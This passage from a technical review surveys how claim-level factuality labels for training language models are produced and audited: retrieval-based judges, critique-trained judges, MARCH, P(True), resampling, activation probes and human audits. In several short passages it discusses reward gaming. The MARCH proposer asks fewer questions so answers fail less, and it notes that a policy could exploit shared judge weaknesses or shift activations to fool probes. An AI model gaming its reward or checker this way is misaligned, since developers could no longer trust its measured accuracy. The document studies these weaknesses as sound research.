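Wikipedia is also reasonably consistent, which matters because FActScore assumes that the pieces of information in its source don't conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates this assumption. It sometimes fails even within one article. Min and colleagues found that a table in the article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala listed one award for his first film as a director, while the text credited the film with several. A judge's label for a claim about his awards would depend on which passage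 the search program retrieved.

Web search covers far more, including recent events and people without a Wikipedia article, but snippets are poor evidence for some claims. The supported claims that Song and colleagues examined read like an encyclopedia, and search results matched their wording or meaning. Many of the rejected claims, such as one that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, would have required a large body of documents to check. Claims in answers to general questions were also longer than those in biographies, averaging 12 words rather than 7, and the connection between a claim's parts may need its own evidence. A source can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and that people regard him as a great martial artist without showing that the victory "solidified" his reputation.

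When a model summarises a report or answers from retrieved files, the developer already has the text that the answer should agree with, and doesn't need to search for evidence or decide which source to trust. The label only measures whether the answer is faithful to that text. A policy trained this way learns to report what a document says, which is a different skill from recalling facts correctly.

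### How much to put into one call

FActScore and VeriScore use a separate call for each claim. This prevents one claim from influencing the verdict on the next, and it suits web search, where each claim has its own results. With a supplied document, separate calls are wasteful because the judge rereads the same text for each claim. In one of the datasets that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on, the documents for a question average about 11,200 words, so checking ten claims separately would mean processing about 112,000 words. Their checker does all its checks in one call and reads the documents once. A developer who combines checks this way should first compare the labels with those from separate calls, since a long list gives a model more chances to skip a claim or mix two up.

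The passages can be divided too. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, found that joining all the evidence into one text could exceed what their judge can take in and diluted the signal from the passage that mattered. Their judge is a small model trained to recognise entailment, that is, whether one text implies another, and it needs no prompt. In their medical experiments it compares the reasoning behind a diagnosis with one section of the patient's record at a time, always together with the main complaint and history. For each section it computes

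$$\Delta = P(\text{entailed})-P(\text{contradicted})$$

and the value furthest from zero, in either direction, decides the result. Suppose that one section gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, so that $\Delta=0.6$, and another gives 0.05 and 0.8, so that $\Delta=-0.75$. The final score is $-0.75$, and the contradiction wins.

Checking a claim against each passage separately, and rejecting it if any passage contradicts it, prevents a clear contradiction from being missed in a long record. But it also lets a single irrelevant passage, perhaps about another person with the same name, override several that support the claim. This method also can't confirm a claim whose parts are supported by different passages. VeriScore's judge can confirm such claims because it sees all the search results at once.

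### Reasons before the verdict

A judge that replies with a single word is fast, and the probability of that word gives a rough measure of the judge's confidence. Alternatively, the judge can write an explanation before its verdict. The explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model produces text from left to right.

FENCE is a judge trained to work this way. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2025), Xie, Zhou and colleagues started from public datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported by a document, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. Because the datasets gave no reasons for the labels, the researchers had a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, write a short critique of each claim and then its own label. They added the critique and label to the training set only if the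 label matched the human one, which it did for 77.2% of the examples.

Xie and colleagues also widened the range of evidence, since most of the original documents were news reports or Wikipedia articles. The larger model searched for each claim with Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people and things. The researchers added the new documents to the training set if the model used them to reach the same label as the human annotators. For the actor Chadwick Boseman's date of birth, for example, the Knowledge Graph returned a brief structured entry and Wikipedia a long paragraph, so the judge learned to handle both. The researchers inspected 45 of these additions by hand and found errors in two critiques and one set of documents.

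They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the result and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a judge that accepts every claim scores 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 66.4% |
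| The same, trained on the human labels | 71.8% |
| The same, with critiques added | 73.7% |
| FENCE (critiques and new documents) | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

An eight-billion-parameter judge thus came close to GPT-4 and beat the model that generated its training data. The commercial models in the comparison are now old, but the result still matters for training, which requires a very large number of labels, because a small judge saves money.

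The table is weaker evidence that writing reasons first helps. Adding critiques raised accuracy by 1.9 points, but it also removed the examples on which the larger model had disagreed with the human label, and some of those labels were wrong. Xie and colleagues think this removal explains one of the largest gains, which was on WiCE, a dataset in which more than half the claims are partly supported. Training on the human labels alone lowered accuracy on WiCE from 65.1% to 64.6%, while training with critiques raised it to 71.7%. They suspect that some of the original training data marked partly supported claims as factual, and that the larger model couldn't write critiques to justify those labels. A run with the same examples removed but no critiques would show how much the reasons contribute.

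A model can also use the judge's critiques to correct its answers, for example by changing Ma's birth year when the judge explains that an article gives it as 1955. Xie and colleagues used FENCE both to revise answers and to rank them for preference training. The factual precision of Llama 3 8B on biographies rose from 51.0% to 65.4%.

### Hiding the answer from the judge

Showing the judge the whole answer would give it the context that short claims lack. But Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge that sees the question, the documents and the answer together tends to check whether the answer is internally consistent, and so accepts errors that the documents would expose.

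MARCH therefore keeps the answer away from the checker. One model has three roles, each with its own prompt. As the *solver*, it answers a question from a set of documents. As the *proposer*, it is given that answer and writes a question for every important number in it. As the *checker*, it gets the documents and the proposer's questions, but not the solver's answer or the numbers in it. It answers each question several times, and its most common reply is compared with the solver's number. The reward is 0 if all the numbers match and −1 otherwise. Training then updates the model on its outputs as solver and checker.

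Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in this way, once on biomedical questions and once on general ones. On RAGTruth and FaithBench, two collections of tests for unfaithful answers, the average share of answers consistent with the documents rose from 55.2% to 74.9% after the biomedical training and 75.2% after the general training. On FACTS Grounding, which uses long documents, it rose from 57.1% to 85.2% and 80.1%, respectively. The true gains are probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same benchmarks.

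It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from hiding the answer from the checker. The comparisons vary the reward, the starting model and whether training updates the checker's part. Updating that part raised the average over seven tests from 59.0% to 61.3% with general questions and from 53.9% to 59.1% with biomedical ones. But the checker can't see the answer in either case, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hiding it.

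Min and colleagues had tried a similar check, in which a model turns a claim into a question, answers it and compares its answer with the one in the claim. This did worse than asking "True or False?", which they attributed to the lack of control over the questions. MARCH gains some control by asking only for numbers and by requiring enough detail in each question to leave one possible answer. Asking only for numbers is a severe restriction, since in the faulty biography of Ma the checker would catch the wrong birth year but not the error about the flute.

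Questions can also reveal part of the answer. In an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, the solver writes that 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe have hallucinations. The proposer then asks for the lower and upper ends of the range. The documents give 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another, and the checker returns those two numbers. A checker asked only how common hallucinations are might not have produced a range.

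Another weakness is that an answer is less likely to fail if the proposer asks fewer questions about it. The average number of questions fell during training, and it fell faster when training also updated the checker. Instructing the proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

### Making the check fast enough

Prompting a large model to check each claim can be expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to run the prompted version of VeriScore on 400 answers from GPT-4o, or about $2.60 an answer, while Min and colleagues paid $4 for a human to check one biography. Song and colleagues reduced the cost by training two small open models on the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a Mistral model to extract claims and a Llama 3 model to judge them. On a single graphics processor, extracting claims from 400 answers took about four hours, and judging 10,000 claims took about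 two.

The original VeriScore is also slow because it works through each answer largely in sequence. At 2 minutes per answer, checking the 40,000 answers behind Chen and colleagues' preference pairs one at a time would take almost eight weeks.

Much of this work can run in parallel. Chen and colleagues extract claims from all of an answer's sentences at once, then start all the web searches together and submit the claims for judging as a batch. A program distributes the extraction and judging requests among several copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The average time fell to under 5 seconds per answer, which would reduce the eight weeks to a little over two days.

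Running the steps in parallel shortens the wait, but each answer still needs about as many searches and judgments, so a developer has to pay for enough hardware to do them at once. Chen and colleagues used the fast version only for training and kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, which makes their results comparable with other work. They also offer the use of a different version for evaluation as partial evidence that the policy hadn't merely adapted to one judge. This is a modest safeguard because both versions follow the same procedure, and a policy could exploit a weakness they share.

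## Labelling claims from a model's own knowledge

If the Wikipedia passages are removed from the FActScore prompt, only a claim and the question "True or False?" remain. A model can still answer from what it learned in pre-training, so the developer pays for one short call and no search. Unlike a label from a search, this label also reflects what the model is likely to get right by itself.

A developer can ask the model how likely a claim is to be true, have it answer the same factual question many times and count how often the answers agree, or read its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. These methods all assume that a model is less sure of its false claims than of its true ones, so they have trouble catching mistakes that it makes confidently. The model can also judge its own claims with reference documents in its prompt, but then the documents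 supply the knowledge.

### Asking for a probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way of asking a model whether an answer is true. The prompt contains a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a proposed answer, George Washington. It then offers two options, (A) for true and (B) for false, and ends where the model would choose one. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True).

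The researchers had first tried multiple-choice questions, on which their large models were well *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the options given a probability of 70% were right. But a model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely. Judging one proposed answer at a time worked better. On right and wrong answers taken from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

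The models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A developer who uses the labels to build preference pairs mainly needs the ranking to be right, while one who accepts every claim above 50% needs accurate probabilities.

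Showing the model some alternatives also helped. One example prompt contains a question about who the third president was, followed by five "brainstormed ideas" sampled from the model (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington). The model then has to judge whether Monroe is right. This improved the judgments considerably for short answers, which are more like single claims, and less for long answers such as computer code.

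Preference training can worsen a model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models without this training, but they also tested some trained on human feedback, which seemed badly miscalibrated. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a choice between two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86%. The researchers warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment can fix, so a developer who lets the policy judge itself should keep checking its calibration during training.

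### Training a model to answer the question

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a *truthfulness reward model* on supported and refuted claims. The model judges claims using only its own knowledge. They prompt it to answer "True" if a claim is entirely correct and "False" if the claim contains errors or goes beyond the model's knowledge. The model's probability becomes the claim's score. The reward model and the policy start from the same pre-trained model, so they begin with the same knowledge.

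Li, Wang and colleagues built the judge's training data by sampling eight answers to each question from the starting model and checking the claims in them against Wikipedia. For the 14-billion-parameter model, these checks produced about 552,000 supported claims and only 26,000 refuted ones, so a judge could be right 95% of the time by accepting every claim. They therefore used each refuted claim three times and dropped enough supported ones to bring the ratio of supported to refuted claims down to two to one.

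They then tested judges of three sizes, each on 3,000 claims, half supported and half refuted.

| Size of judge | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| 32 billion | 77.8% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

At every size, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy more than the later training did. A developer without half a million labelled claims can get most of the benefit from a prompt with good examples.

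The 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy of 83.5% is less impressive on real answers, where far fewer than half of the claims are false. The published scores imply that it accepts about 88% of supported claims and rejects about 79% of refuted ones. Among a thousand claims from the starting model's answers that Wikipedia either supports or refutes, about 954 would be supported and 46 refuted. The judge would reject about 113 of the supported claims and 36 of the refuted ones, so about three out of four rejected claims would be true. Using the judge's probability instead of a yes or no reduces the effect of these mistakes but does not remove them.

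The judge is also prompted to label a claim "False" if it goes beyond the judge's knowledge. The training data contained no examples of claims that were "False" for this reason alone, because the undecided claims were missing from it.

The trained judge still seems to give a better signal than plain P(True). On LongFact questions, the 14-billion-parameter model had a factual precision of 68.5% before training. A published method that uses P(True) raised it to 71.8%, and the truthfulness scores raised it to 79.3%. The comparison is loose, because the second run also rewarded general quality and penalised excessive length.

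### Answering the same question twenty times

The resampling method of Tian and colleagues counts the model's sampled answers to a question instead of asking it for a probability. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, using a prompt that contains examples about Hillary Clinton and LeBron James, followed by the new person's name and the claim. The questions have to be specific. If the question is only what Yo-Yo Ma plays, a model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and the count would understate its confidence that he plays the cello. Asking what *instrument* he plays avoids this.

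A few examples in the prompt keep the 20 sampled replies short and well formed. Equivalent replies form a group, and the claim's score is the share of replies in the largest group. The passage's score is the average of its claims' scores. The following invented counts illustrate this for four claims from the faulty biography.

| Claim | Answers to the question | Largest group | Answers that match the claim |
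|---|---|---|---|
| Ma's birth year is 1951 | 1955 (18), 1951 (1), 1956 (1) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ma's birthplace is Paris | Paris (17), New York (3) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ma is a flutist | Cello (20) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ma's career began at ten | Five (7), four (6), seven (4), ten (3) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Only one of the four claims is true, yet the method gives the passage 0.78. The score measures how sure the model is of its own answer, and the program never compares that answer with the claim. The claim about the flute gets the maximum score because the model is certain that Ma plays the cello. Counting only the answers that match the claim, as in the last column, would catch such errors.

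Tian and colleagues nevertheless trained models on the largest group's share, and those models made fewer errors. A likely reason is that a model that answers "cello" every time it is asked seldom writes "flute". Most of its errors concern facts it barely knows, such as the age at which a career began, and its answers about those facts vary. If so, training on these scores would teach the policy to write about things it knows well but do little to correct errors on familiar facts.

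The form of the question also affects the score. For medical answers, some of the examples in the prompt are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump. These questions suggest the claim, and if every reply is "yes" or "no", the score cannot fall below 0.5. A shortcut skips the questions and resamples only the names in the original text. Biographies from a model trained with it were 69.3% correct, compared with 84.0% with full questions.

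Tian and colleagues grouped the answers in two ways. The first used a simple program that treats two answers as the same if they contain the same words, ignoring common words such as "in" and "the". It would match "Paris" with "in Paris" but not with "Paris, France". If six of the 17 correct answers in the table had included the country, this program would have lowered the score for Ma's birthplace from 0.85 to 0.55. The second used GPT-3.5 to decide which answers meant the same, a method that should be more accurate.

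| Grouping | Score | Biographies correct | Medical answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Largest group | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Largest group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Same words | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |

*Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over all the groups. Word matching produced better preference pairs than GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs in the same direction for every claim, which leaves the order of the answers mostly intact, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. But they used 12 samples per question in these comparisons instead of 20, tested the biographies on only 59 people, and did not try a stronger model than GPT-3.5. The result is a good reason to try word matching first, since it is simpler, but it is only weak evidence that word matching would beat a current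 model.

Tian and colleagues always took the 20 answers for each claim from Llama-1, even when the policy was Llama-2, so Llama-2 was trained on labels that reflected Llama-1's knowledge rather than its own. The method needs no search, but labelling a biography with 26 claims takes 520 short answers, where P(True) would take 26.

### Reading the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The model may compute something related to whether a claim is true without this affecting what it writes, and a probe could detect it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They applied the method to the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

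They first had Gemma answer questions from a version of LongFact extended to about 20,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, picked out the checkable parts of the answers and used web search to label each as supported or not. The researchers then trained two probes to reproduce this work from Gemma's activations. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. On answers held back from training, the second probe ranked a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time.

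When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets a new prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a passage that fits its choice. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy itself, training could shift its activations until the probes scored bad corrections as good. With a frozen copy, the policy can only raise its reward by writing different text. It might still find text that the probes wrongly reward, since learned judges can lose accuracy as a policy changes. Prasad and colleagues later ran the same probes on the trained policy and found that the probes selected good corrections just as well, which suggests that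 training had not corrupted the activations they read.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it comes from retractions and corrections inserted while the trained model is answering. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, breaks down the reduction. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 90 without these insertions, because its behaviour has changed. Inserting them prevents another 35, since later sentences no longer build on the errors. The retractions and corrections themselves resolve 12.5 more, which leaves 42.5.

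Only the first 10 points come from the trained weights, and they are a side effect, because training rewarded corrections and retractions, never the original answers. Much of the 35 points comes from the probes and little from training, since the untrained Gemma already achieved 24.9 with the same probes and with its corrections inserted in the same way. To reach the full 58%, the policy must also write 32 versions of each correction, and the reward probes choose the best. A developer who uses the model without these additions can expect a figure closer to 10% than 58%.

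When the probes were used with corrections inserted into the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false according to Gemini's labels, but they caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%. Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistake it made consistently would count as a success both there and in the probes' scores. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

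The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same steps, or 90 times as much. Goodfire gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps, and says the same budget would have paid for three to five steps using Gemini with web search. A developer also has to pay for Gemini to label the probes' training data, but only once.

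Prasad and colleagues also had Gemma rate 256 of its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used the highest-rated one, but the success rate was nearly 15 points lower than when the probes chose. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a ranking that the model cannot put into words. Goodfire suggests that a model might not use such information because the task may not make clear that it calls for facts rather than fiction, because earlier training may have rewarded confident invention, or because the part of the network that checks a fact may have little connection to the part that writes it. The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma rated its corrections without that training. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to judge claims in words, like the one that Li, Wang and colleagues built.

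A probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model, through an extra output attached to the network, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, it ranked a trivia question it could answer above one it couldn't 86% of the time. On school mathematics the figure was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Goodfire's main tests used new questions from the same dataset as the training data, so they don't establish how well its probes transfer.

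### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a policy has learned that Gerhard Fischer invented the metal detector and generates this claim in 20 out of 20 samples. Resampling gives the false claim a perfect score, above a true claim that the policy gets right only 12 times. Training would then favour answers that contain the mistake. Collecting more questions does not help, because these errors are systematic and do not average out.

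Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors impair detection. They asked four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trivia and science questions. When a model's preferred answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. If all 15 meant the same as the first, they called the error *self-consistent*. They then tested how well different methods distinguished each kind of error from right answers, using equal numbers of both kinds of error. The figures below are averages over the four models and two sets of questions. Each is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50.

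| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

For resampling, the objection holds completely. Self-consistent errors have perfect agreement by definition, while some right answers vary a little, so the method does slightly worse than guessing. P(True) and the probes lose accuracy but still do better than guessing. So even when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its own assessment of that answer can help identify the error, and its activations can help more. The probes were trained on labelled examples, as in Goodfire's work, so part of their advantage comes from outside knowledge.

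Resampling misses a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors, which resampling misses, stayed about as common or increased slightly. The test used short questions with one right answer, so it doesn't show how common self-consistent errors are among the claims in a long biography.

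Li, Wang and colleagues concede that training on a model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They reply that the truthfulness reward model was trained on Wikipedia labels, which can correct some of those mistakes. This should work for mistakes that resemble the refuted claims in the training data. For an obscure fact that the data never covered, the reward model has only the knowledge it shares with the policy.

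Another model often makes different mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined that probe's score with the first model's. For a small Qwen model's answers to the science questions, the first probe alone scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model raised this to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.845 with a Llama model of the same size, and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best combination did not use the first model's activations. The label then no longer comes from the model's own knowledge, though producing it still requires no search.

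Models may also favour their own writing when they act as judges. Kadavath and colleagues report that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, which makes those answers harder to judge than answers written by people. But they also found that models of every size could more easily sort answers into right and wrong when the answers came from smaller models. If authorship were the main problem, a small model should have particular trouble with its own answers. It seems at least as likely that a capable model's errors are harder for any judge to spot. A model also usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

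There is some evidence in favour of self-judgment. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer itself than which the other could answer. The policy's own scores can therefore help to identify gaps in its knowledge, but a developer who wants to catch false claims that the policy assigns high confidence to needs a judge that was trained on different data or can look the claims up.

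## How accurate the labels are

Public datasets such as LLM-AggreFact measure how well a judge labels claims that other researchers collected. A developer also needs to know how often the judge mislabels the policy's own claims, and whether it more often labels false claims as true or true claims as false. To find out, people have to label a sample of the policy's claims.

### Auditing a sample of labels

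The developer draws equal numbers of claims the judge accepted and claims it rejected. If the judge accepts 95% of a policy's claims, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 rejections, too few to show how often rejections are wrong. Taking only one claim from each answer also helps, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on several claims about one little-known person.

Two people then label every claim separately, using the same evidence and the same written rules, without seeing the judge's labels. People who see a verdict first tend to shift their own judgement towards it. The auditor for *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, therefore worked from a copy of the data with the automatic scores hidden and reviewed the disagreements only afterwards. In one experiment, all 35 disagreements were parsing errors, which a developer can fix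 without changing the judge.

An audit should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because overall agreement hides the difference and flatters a judge that accepts everything when most claims are true. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

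### The 300-claim audit

Amatya and colleagues published an audit of VeriScore's labels in October 2026. They drew 50 claims from each of six models (Llama 3.1 and five versions of it trained for factuality), with at most one claim per answer. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to general instructions. They balanced the sample by VeriScore's verdict and by a second automatic label for whether a claim is relevant to the question.

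Two of the researchers labelled the claims. For each claim, they saw the question, the sentence the claim came from, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. They accepted a claim only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it. If the results neither supported nor contradicted it, they chose "cannot tell", which the comparison below counts as "not supported", as VeriScore does. They were not allowed to search further or use their own knowledge.

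| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. The 84% is higher because it covers only the 203 claims that both labeled the same way, which leaves out many of the hard ones.

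Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. These are extraction errors. For example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a list of a singer's releases and labelled them "supported". Extraction fails far more often on medical advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) checked three answers by hand and found that only 14 of the 75 claims extracted with FActScore's prompt were valid. Some of the invalid claims reported events that no source could confirm, such as a talk with the patient's doctor, and others had lost a condition that the advice depended on. An audit should therefore let annotators mark a claim as unusable, since no label for such a claim can be right.

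Of the 203 consensus claims, VeriScore correctly judged 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. These percentages imply about 122 acceptances, of which four were wrong, and 81 rejections, of which 28 were wrong. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that the search results supported. Because there were only about 81 rejections, the true accuracy for rejected claims could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 75%.

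### What those rates would do to a score

Suppose that the same rates held for every claim, and that VeriScore measured a factual precision of 0.35, which is what the untrained model scored on biographies. The search results would then support 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones:

$$0.35\times0.97+0.65\times0.35\approx0.57$$

The developer would believe that about a third of the model's claims were supported when the real share was over half.

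The same arithmetic gives the error rates among true and false claims, if "true" means supported by the search results. Out of 1,000 claims, 567 would be true, and VeriScore would reject 228 of them, or 40%. It would accept about 10 of the 433 false ones, or 2%. The audit's raw counts give 19% and 7%, because 60% of the consensus claims were acceptances, compared with 35% in this example. Before quoting such rates, a developer has to weight the audit by how common each label is among all the claims. At a precision of 0.35, overall agreement would also fall from 84% to 76%.

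The sample doesn't justify using 0.57 as an estimate for any model. Its error rates exclude about a third of the claims, including all those on which the annotators disagreed. Half of the sampled claims had the label "irrelevant", compared with only about one in eight of the supported claims in the untrained model's biographies. The sample also combines two kinds of question and six models, and a sixth of it comes from a model that makes fewer than one claim per biography.

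The annotators judged only whether the search results support a claim, so the share of claims that are true could be even higher. Amatya and colleagues conclude only that the measured precision is, if anything, too low.

### How other judges compare with people

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three automatic checkers on 786 claims from 18 biographies. Three university students, who could use the whole web, labelled the claims, and all three agreed on 685 of them. FActScore matched the students' majority label on 70.0% of the claims, SAFE on 84.5%, and BAFE, the researchers' own checker, on 89.3%. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only for claims that the page doesn't support.

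Automated checkers can reject a true claim when the text they consult doesn't mention it. FActScore rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked only the Wikipedia article about Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography. SAFE rejected a claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the search snippets didn't mention them, though several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support the claim. SAFE also rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, even after five searches, which kept returning a line about its 50 nominations for awards of all kinds.

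OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports lower agreement. A judge with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the judge on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did, and it took this as a reason to trust the judge.

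This is plausible, since a person can easily miss a wrong date that a browsing model looks up. But the card doesn't report the number of claims checked, how often two people agreed, or how the disagreements split between false acceptances and false rejections. Inspecting only the disagreements also misses any errors that the judge and the people share. The result needn't conflict with the audit of VeriScore, because VeriScore reads only short search snippets and so is more likely to reject true claims.

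Newer judges often agree with people more closely. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims from peer reviews. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It accepted 0.5% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The paper warns that this result doesn't establish how accurate its labels are on LongFact, where the judge had no reference answers or search engine.

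Some judges err towards acceptance. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three judges with two annotators, who labelled separate samples. Agreement ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the judge and the annotator. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, wrongly rejecting six claims in that annotator's sample and wrongly accepting 14. A developer therefore can't rely on the error rates from someone else's audit, even to guess which kind of error is more common.

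Published rates can also be inconsistent with each other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports an overall agreement of 92.7% on 1,000 claims, with a false-positive rate of 4.1% and a false-negative rate of 5.7%. Under the usual definitions these figures can't all be right, because the overall error rate, here 7.3%, must lie between the false-positive and false-negative rates. Readers can calculate every rate themselves if an audit publishes its counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

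### Harder evidence and more context

A judge does better when it is given the one passage that settles a claim than when it has to find it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the difference on claims from Japanese answers to questions about misleading information on social media. Three professional annotators labelled 1,913 claims, at a cost of about $7.50 each. The judges classified 1,738 of these claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

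The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance over the three labels so that the rare "refuted" counts as much as the common "supported". Random guessing scores 0.31. In every row, the prompt also gives the date the researchers collected the evidence.

| What the judge sees besides the claim | Four open models (8–12 billion parameters) | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
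| No evidence | 0.42–0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The deciding passage | 0.67–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The deciding passage, the question and the whole answer | 0.33–0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Showing the whole answer reduced accuracy most for the small models. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from labeling 54% of claims "supported" to 93%, although the prompt told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. This makes it more likely that some of the extra claims accepted under DnDScore, which also shows a small judge the context of a claim, were accepted by mistake. A developer with a small judge should restore the missing names in each claim and leave the rest of the answer out of the prompt.

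All six judges were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details. Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on the first kind and 77% on the second. Background details make up most of an answer, so average accuracy can be high even when the judge does badly on the claims readers care about most. An audit can reveal this if the annotators also mark which claims answer the question.

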